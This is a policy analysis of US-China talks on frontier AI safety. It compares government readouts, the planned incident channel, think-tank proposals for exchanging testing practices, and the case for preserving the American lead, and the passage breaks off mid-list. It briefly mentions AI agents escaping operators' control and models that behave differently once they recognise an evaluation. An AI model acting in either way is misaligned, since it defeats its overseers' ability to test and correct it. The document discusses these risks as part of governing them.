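# Prospects for US-China Agreement on Frontier AI Safety Despite Information Conflict

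## What the two governments have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have held a handful of official talks about the dangers of AI since 2024. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between the two sides had produced a further understanding that humans should have a part in any major military action involving AI. This understanding does not appear in the Chinese account of the meeting.

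The commitments on this list appear in fact sheets, news-agency reports and interviews, not in treaties. Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and outsiders can often judge how firm an agreement is only by comparing the two.

### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from them. In a May 2026 interview about the talks, Bessent named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading American companies, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter report *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Prominent Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

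A person or group could cause that harm by misusing a model on purpose. Tsinghua CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the example of biology, where small groups or even individuals might gain abilities that only advanced state laboratories used to have. A model may also cause harm by accident, when it fails or behaves in a way that nobody intended. An accident can do further damage between hostile governments, because one may mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other.

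Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, is more serious than an ordinary malfunction. It worries officials more now that companies sell models as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

Military use raises a different problem, since the government that deploys the system wants it to work. A commander might hand a decision to software that acts too fast for anyone to correct, and an agreement on military use has to restrain the same governments that negotiate it. Past arms-control talks dealt mostly with this kind of threat, from one state to another. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that AI adds threats from non-state groups and from misaligned systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. The article also notes that competing private companies drive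 AI development in the United States. A promise by Washington therefore affects the laboratories only if Washington can get the companies to cooperate.

### Information conflict and the three tracks of diplomacy

The talks are taking place during an information conflict, a rivalry through propaganda, covert influence, censorship and public accusation. The two sides accuse each other over AI too. In early September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 9 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that she had not read the reports, that Washington should stop making unfounded accusations, and that China owed its progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain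 from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Just over two weeks later, the two governments announced their dialogue on AI.

Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track one is between governments, track two is between private experts, and track 1.5 includes both officials and private experts. According to Tsinghua CISS, when governments are not speaking, think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can keep discussing risk assessment and crisis decisions through track two, and the consensus they build may later support official negotiations. The commitments of 2024 and 2026 all come from track one.

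### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Apart from multilateral gatherings such as the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, official contact on AI began in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a study from Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, describes the results as modest.

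The Geneva delegations issued no joint statement and announced no projects or rules, according to Geopolitechs. In separate readouts, Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive", Beijing called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both said they wanted to continue. In the same readouts, the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI sector, including chip export controls.

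The delegations also differed in make-up. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, which included officials who specialise in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks, while the United States saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. This inference rests on the make-up of the delegations, but it is plausible. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, cites the stalled Geneva meeting as the reason future delegations should pair senior officials with technical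 experts.

Biden and Xi last met as presidents that November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. Afterwards the White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI must not decide on a nuclear strike.

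The commitment is narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons and not mentioning AI. Either military could still put AI into the systems that feed that decision, such as early warning or communications. Tsinghua CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and recommends that the two sides look for red lines both can accept. The announcement also included no way to verify that either side is keeping its word.

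The official talks then lapsed. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and his administration at first showed little interest in the dialogue. Most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips and computing power. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the track-one dialogue. A month later, at the Munich Security Conference, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation against catastrophic AI risks. The newsletter aisafetychina reported both remarks and cautioned that such views are not official policy. But just before Trump travelled to Beijing, the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, described AI safety as a challenge common to both countries.

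### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's mid-May 2026 visit to China was the first by a US president since 2017. The White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (17 May 2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, Chinese assurances on rare earths, and two new bodies to manage trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

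On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guo gave no date or agenda for the dialogue.

American officials confirmed the plan in television interviews. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said they had discussed it. He said guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other", but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite. He told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. That aim would not put either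 government at a disadvantage against the other. It is also much narrower than the joint work Guo described on developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity.

### Washington, September 2026

The first talks under the new arrangement took place during a trade negotiation. He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic relations with the United States, brought a delegation there for the eighth round of trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit, and AI was one of the subjects. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", a description that excludes the Geneva talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive",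 a standard diplomatic phrase.

On 21 September, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, or "incident line", for security incidents involving AI, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a report on the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. The dialogue was to seek a common understanding of the main risks. Bessent's example was agents that escape control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao.

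Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese readout, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*, The Next Web). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) says in its headline that Xi urged AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. Trump's stated reason was to preserve American leadership.

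The White House published the outcome late the following night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI word for word. The two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in order "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The next exchange would occur by November 2026, and they also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

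Beijing announced the same two measures on 26 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for "AI-related incidents". The two governments' texts closely match in substance, probably because officials had settled the wording together.

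Neither measure limits what a company or an army may build. The dialogue commits the governments to exchange views, and the incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding. Even so, this was more than the Geneva talks had produced. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up separate work on crisis communications between their militaries.

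The clearest difference between the two texts is the name of the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. In AI research, superintelligence normally means a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the Trump administration uses it as a synonym for AI, so the SI Dialogue covers current models as well as future ones. Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout and reported no agreement on terms. Its English report on the Shenzhen meeting in November also used "artificial intelligence". If the presidents did agree on a common term, only the US government has adopted it in public. The difference matters little in practice as long as both sides understand "SI incidents" and "AI-related incidents"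 to mean the same thing, but a detailed protocol would have to define the term.

Washington also set a limit on the dialogue. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This is in tension with Beijing's position, held since before Geneva, that the United Nations should have the central role in AI rules.

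### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to use the next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carried the Reuters report. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

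Testing before release was the most specific item either government had proposed. With it, the talks would shift from warnings after something goes wrong to comparisons of how each side tries to prevent it.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi proposed that the two countries strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Elsewhere in the readout, Xinhua reported that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but it did not use that word about AI. The readout does not mention military uses of AI.

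Bessent gave the American version a day later, in a CNBC interview after his return. He counted an understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, he said the presidents had agreed that people must always have a part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

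These wordings differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile battery firing automatically at an incoming rocket. "Major military operation" would exclude most such decisions and cover little beyond the decision to start a large attack. "Involved" is also vague, since it would include a human who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds, whereas the 2024 Lima statement referred to human control. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, and his interview shouldn't be read as a treaty, but for now it is the only text of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

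Beijing's readout neither confirms nor contradicts the military point. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include weapons, so the Chinese government may regard the matter as covered. Alternatively, Bessent may have presented a general exchange of sentiments as an agreement. The published accounts fit both explanations. In Lima, the two countries agreed on a shared formula on nuclear weapons. After Shenzhen, only the American side has so far described a shared formula on everything else.

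Asked about rivalry, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview, he insisted that competition had nothing to do with the military understanding. Days earlier, the US government had tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips. Bessent also said the presidents did not discuss the spying allegations involving a former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which Beijing had called a smear. At the Shenzhen talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

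It is unclear whether officials held the November round of the SI Dialogue. It had not yet taken place on 17 November, and neither the Chinese readout of 19 November nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks the next day mentions a session. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caixin (财新网), still described the next dialogue as set for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had announced two weeks earlier. Officials may have met privately, postponed the round, or counted the presidents' conversation as the round. In September, the Korean news agency Yonhap had already taken "next exchange" to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If a separate session did take place,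 neither side's account of the summit records a result from it.

### The readouts side by side

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | The White House left AI out of its fact sheet. Trump and Bessent spoke of possible guardrails in interviews. | The foreign ministry announced an agreement to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua reported. | Only Beijing made a formal announcement. |
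| Washington, September 2026 | The White House announced an SI Dialogue, a channel for "SI incidents" and joint use of the term "super intelligence". | Xinhua reported an AI dialogue and a channel for "AI-related incidents". | The measures match. Beijing did not adopt or mention the new term. |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent said that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in major military actions, as AsiaOne reported. | Xinhua reported Xi's call to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. | Beijing's text has nothing on military AI and presents no AI agreement. |

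In May Beijing announced more than Washington did, and in November the reverse was true. The September meeting was the only one of the three where both governments described the same agreement at the same time, so the SI Dialogue and the incident channel are the firmest results of the year.

### Who runs the talks

The Treasury has handled the work on the American side. Bessent pressed for the channel in the talks before the Washington summit, explained it to the press and set out the plans for Shenzhen. Kratsios has spoken for the White House on the channel's limits. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation to the trade round that included the AI talks, and China's commerce ministry reported on them. Xi himself has raised the subject at both summits since.

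This is a marked change from Geneva, where diplomats and security officials led. The finance and trade officials' one advantage is that they meet often, since the September session was their eighth round of consultations. The risk is that AI safety becomes one more item in a bargain over tariffs and chips, and suffers when that bargain runs into trouble. Trade negotiators are also no better placed than diplomats to judge whether a model has escaped its operators' control, so the Brookings authors' call for technical experts applies at least as much to this arrangement as to the old one.

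### What is missing from the incident channel

The channel is still mostly a plan. The September announcements referred to an agreement to establish it, and Bessent used the same words on 10 November. Neither government has said that it is working.

They have not published what would count as an incident either. Before the summit the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, but the fact sheet did not define them, as Stan noted. The American news site Axios made a similar point. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would be serious enough and what kind of notice each side would give. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that no one had said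 publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The last gap is serious. If a Chinese laboratory lost track of an agent that was spreading through foreign networks, the published terms would not oblige Beijing to warn Washington. If Beijing did send a warning, Washington would have no duty to believe it, reply, share what it knows or hold back from retaliation while the facts come in.

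Chinese negotiators seem to have known that these questions were open. A person involved in the Chinese side of the talks told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides left the specifics for November because they had very little time before the Washington summit. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed what remained to be settled: a shared definition of major risk, which events each side must report, the deadline for reporting them, what information to share, and the consequences of failing to report. Because the source is anonymous and the outlet semi-official, the list shows what Beijing wants the public to think it wants, rather than its negotiating position. It is still more demanding than anything American officials have described, particularly in its last item, since a penalty for not reporting would make a voluntary hotline mandatory.

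None of the AI commitments has legal force. A treaty would need a signed text and, in the United States, the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the two presidents have published no signed text on AI. Either government could abandon the dialogue without breaking any law, much as the Geneva talks lapsed after one meeting and a change of president. The next opportunity for a firmer written agreement is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Reuters listed import duties and a tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

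## The case for a narrow agreement on shared dangers

Some American analysts think nonbinding commitments are about the right goal for now. They argue that two rivals can make an AI catastrophe less likely by comparing how each tries to prevent one, even if neither promises the other anything. Two Washington think tanks, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Brookings Institution, published the fullest versions of this view in July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits.

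### "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) starts from what each country does alone. Each government keeps advancing AI while also working to make it safer, because it considers safety essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Each country therefore makes the most consequential decisions domestically and out of self-interest. Sheehan, a Carnegie fellow who studies Chinese AI, thinks mutually binding agreements are probably impossible at present.

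Talks between the governments would help each side build safer systems and see what safety work the other is doing. Sheehan thinks it matters more that both countries get better at safety than that they follow the same rules, since even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful.

The Americans have more to offer on technical research, especially tests for dangerous abilities such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading an operator's control, while the Chinese have more experience with regulation. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing for models, with technical standards written jointly by experts from industry, universities and government. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how this system works, though he does not want Washington to copy it, because many parts conflict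 with American values on free speech and state power over companies. Private experts could handle the less sensitive subjects in track two talks.

Sharing tests carries a risk because working out how to test for an ability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, a country should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. He offers no way to measure either quantity, so officials would have to judge case by case. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests that officials discuss general approaches to testing instead.

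A narrow agreement would not require either side to believe the other's promises. American officials cannot simply accept a Chinese statement that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", but in a dialogue they can often tell whether the other delegation has thought hard about the risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from its intentions. It matters because leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume there are none and race harder.

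Even if a delegation is well briefed, its country's laboratories may not run the tests it describes. Sheehan accepts this and would combine impressions from the meetings with an analysis of the other side's interests.

He also rejects loosening American export controls in return for more Chinese safety work. He would expect Beijing's effort to be half-hearted, and he thinks Washington should walk away if looser controls are all Chinese officials want.

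### The Brookings proposal

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's word "parallel" and work out what the meetings should look like. Technical specialists from the main agencies on both sides would meet often and on a regular schedule. They would begin with a short list of risks:

- models that help people carry out cyberattacks;
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use;
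- unreliable models, whose false statements, defective code or bad advice could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

For each risk, the specialists would compare how they test models before release, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They would also compare ways of reducing the risk, such as keeping a model inside a secure environment. Neither side would make adopting a safeguard conditional on the other doing the same.

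MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model. They argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of the decision, so the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce this. This reading is plausible, but if it is right, the statement probably changed neither military's conduct, and its value would lie in what each government learned about the other.

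The paper's call to pair senior officials with technical experts is a response to the Geneva talks, where the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In July its authors feared this would happen again because of rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

The proposal would exclude three subjects, including export controls, which it would leave to separate talks. It also says Washington should not use safety talks as another way to limit Chinese capabilities.

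They would also leave out American pressure on China to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies release almost all their models this way, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration also encourages open models at home. The specialists could still work on the unsolved technical problem of keeping safeguards in place after users modify a model.

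The last exclusion is Chinese access to the strongest American models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to strengthen their defences. That group has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but quote industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in Washington.

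### Testing the argument from shared risk

Both proposals rest on three premises: the harms of frontier AI cross borders, neither country gains from the other's accident, and a modest exchange gives away little. If all three hold, the governments should share what they know about safety even if their relations are otherwise poor.

The gravest harms are the ones that most clearly cross borders. Singer (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophe anywhere, whether its makers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Harm from the unreliable models on the Brookings list is less likely to cross borders. If faulty code shuts down one province's power grid, most of the damage stays in that province.

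In DigiChina's May 2026 specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Beijing then grew concerned, she writes, that American firms would develop powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this concern gives Beijing a real incentive to support an agreement on best practices.

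But Beijing's concern is partly fear of the United States, and the obvious remedy is access to the models, which the Brookings proposal excludes. In the same forum, Triolo suggested that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses. The narrow agenda may therefore offer Beijing the least help with its main worry. Singer has better evidence that the two countries see the risks similarly. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's.

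Neither country seems likely to gain if the other accidentally helps someone start a pandemic or loses control of an AI agent that spreads through networks worldwide. The shared interest in cybersecurity is less clear. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation there despite accusations of AI theft. But governments that spy on each other also have a reason to want some of each other's security weaknesses to remain unfixed.

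A country can also suffer from a rival's accident and still gain from taking risks itself. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up, according to *Bessent*, an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026). Shared danger therefore gives both governments a reason to want safety, but it doesn't determine how much speed either would give up for it. Sheehan's approach avoids this problem by asking for no sacrifice, so it does little for any safeguard that would make a country lose its lead.

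Singer proposes firm limits on what the two sides reveal in an exchange. Neither should explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share the specialised knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He wants the US government to prepare with the companies, which know best what would reveal their secrets.

Some useful subjects seem to carry little risk. Better sandboxes (isolated test environments), for example, do not make the models inside them more capable. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested comparing methods for building sandboxes that can contain a model, evaluating loss of control, and testing systems that may behave differently once they recognise an evaluation, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

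Still, some supporters value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. Former US officials say the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can hope to learn the same about the United States, so Washington gives up some information too. The case for a narrow agreement holds if that loss is small compared with the gain in safety, as it probably is for sandboxes and general testing methods.

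The narrowing gap between the two countries further reduces the loss from accidental disclosure, because Chinese laboratories would soon discover for themselves much of what an American expert might accidentally reveal. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with about 15 percent earlier in the year. Opponents can answer that a small lead needs more protection.

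### Whether exchange without obligation changes anything

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. He would keep export controls out of the talks, as the Brookings programme does. His demand for constraints points to the main objection to that programme, which is that exchanging best practices changes nothing if each side only does what it would have done anyway. A laboratory may know the best test for bioweapons knowledge and skip it to release its model a month earlier.

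Defenders of the narrow approach reply that binding limits are not currently achievable. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage and said that "the short answer is no". He cited the two sides' different views of the risks and a lack of the data such negotiations need. An exchange could begin to narrow those differences and supply the data. MacCarthy and Schonander also accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue eventually, once regular contact has restored a minimum of trust.

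They also answer, more practically, that people often fail to make AI safe because they do not know how, so better methods can change what laboratories do even if laboratories have no duty to use them. This is convincing for problems that developers want to solve but can't, such as models that detect when they are being tested. It is much less convincing where a good test exists but takes time or money to run.

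Regular contact may be worth having in itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start with "selective sharing", in which each side gives the other limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and would expand the sharing over time.

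Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel might not be enough, in which case the two countries would "need to adapt quickly". That would be difficult, because governments that had only exchanged advice would have no tested way of checking each other's laboratories and would have to devise one during an emergency.

### How close Bessent's agenda comes

The agenda Bessent described in his New York speech on 10 November is close to this programme. According to *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the Treasury's text, each country would use the incident channel to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

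| Subject | Sheehan | MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Share tests for dangerous abilities, or general approaches if details are too risky | Compare testing protocols and red teaming before release | Exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release |
| Incidents | Share emerging threats | Perhaps contact each other between meetings about urgent developments | Open a direct channel for prompt warnings |
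| Export controls | Never trade them for safety | Discuss them separately | Left out of the dialogue's agenda |
| Military AI | Not discussed | Not on the starting list | Human involvement in major military actions |

In July the Brookings paper said it was too much to expect the crisis mechanism that Triolo had proposed, with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and other dangers. Ten weeks later the governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but without published red lines. The paper was therefore right to doubt that red lines would come soon, but slightly too cautious about the channel.

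In May, Bessent told CNBC that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and then roll them out worldwide, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Sheehan expects each country to learn from the other. By November Bessent had also begun to speak of an exchange, though he may still expect Washington to give most of the advice.

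Events in November gave some support to keeping chips separate from the AI talks. Just before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened chip limits that also covered chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reported, yet the presidents still discussed AI. Leaving the talks to trade officials is further from the Brookings advice.

### What would show the view right or wrong by 2028

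At the October event, Sheehan said the November round would be worthwhile if it produced a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that might cross borders. Chan said he hoped for both and thought both were feasible. By early December, neither government had reported either. A few weeks' delay proves little, but if the two sides still have no regular schedule and no working channel by the end of 2027, even these modest goals will have been too ambitious.

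Regular meetings alone would be weak evidence of success, because the programme's aims are low enough to be met without making any model safer. Stronger evidence would be a Chinese regulator or an American laboratory adopting a test learned from the other side, or the technical sessions continuing through another round of chip restrictions or a breakdown in trade talks. The strongest would be a real warning sent through the incident channel, especially one that embarrassed the government sending it.

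The view would look wrong if Chinese officials made further safety talks depend on chips, or if laboratories in either country kept releasing models without the tests their own delegates had recommended. It would also look wrong if the two governments soon signed binding limits, because Sheehan's proposal and the Brookings one would then have been too modest.

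## The case for keeping the American lead before making deals

Other Americans think the United States is safest when its companies develop each dangerous AI capability before Chinese companies do. They judge any agreement by whether it preserves that lead.

Claude Mythos is probably the best example for this view. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix the software flaws the model had exposed, and planned to do the same with smaller banks, The Daily Signal reported. The banks had time for this because Anthropic kept the model from the public. If a Chinese company had built an equally capable model first and released its weights, criminals could have downloaded it on the same day as the banks' security teams, and nobody could have recalled it.

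A lead also gives laboratories time to be careful. A laboratory whose nearest rival is a year behind can spend three extra months on testing and still release first.

Talks could shrink the American lead. Beijing might demand advanced chips in return for cooperation, or learn about American methods through technical exchanges. It might also sign a limit that in practice slowed only American firms. An American company that broke the limit would risk lawsuits and leaks to the press, while outsiders would struggle to find out whether a Chinese company had complied.

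### Talking without accepting limits

The Trump administration holds a version of this view that leaves room for talks. In May Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance", and that the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all. If he is right, Washington can hold talks as long as it gives up no capability by doing so.

Trump has been blunter, posting before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", The Business Times reported. In Shenzhen he told the APEC leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya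 yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation.

The first wording would rule out strict American rules as well as international ones. The second matches Kratsios's use of "globalist" in September and is probably closer to what Trump meant. Both would allow a hotline or an exchange of testing methods but exclude a joint limit on what laboratories may build.

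The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, also worked with the National Security Council to write the November 2026 rule that cut Chinese companies' access to rented American chips, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The administration evidently sees no contradiction between leading the dialogue and restricting China's access to chips.

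### The Heritage Foundation's doubts

Two weeks before the September summit, the conservative Heritage Foundation published *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), which advises officials to doubt that any guardrails they cannot enforce or verify will "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". Harding would rather see no new agreement than one that trades a lasting strategic advantage for a temporary diplomatic gain.

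He cites what happened to the promises from the Beijing summit in May. By July, reporters had heard that the Boeing order was "falling apart", and Chinese buyers had only recently started buying soybeans in quantity. If Beijing is slow to keep promises that anyone can check against shipping records, it seems naive to rely on its promises about software inside a laboratory.

This is a fair point, but soybean purchases mainly benefit American farmers, whereas a test that keeps a model from helping terrorists build a pathogen also protects China. Beijing therefore has more reason to keep a promise to run such tests, even when nobody is checking.

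In an earlier paper, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) concluded that "grand bargains" between the two countries were unlikely. He wanted Washington to deny Chinese trade and investment proposals by default, and he listed AI among the sectors where Chinese investment could harm American security. To show how little the governments trust each other, he noted that the American delegation had orders to throw away everything it had received in Beijing.

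Heritage and the administration disagree most clearly about chips. Harding opposes any arrangement that sends China more of America's most advanced chips, while the administration has allowed some sales since January. The harder sceptics are therefore criticising current American policy as well as possible deals.

### What the chip controls allow and forbid

Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run frontier models, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet match the best American designs. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are its main way of lengthening the American lead.

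In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously started from a presumption of denial. For chips up to roughly the H200's power they now decide case by case, if the exporter meets several conditions:

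- the sale must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them;
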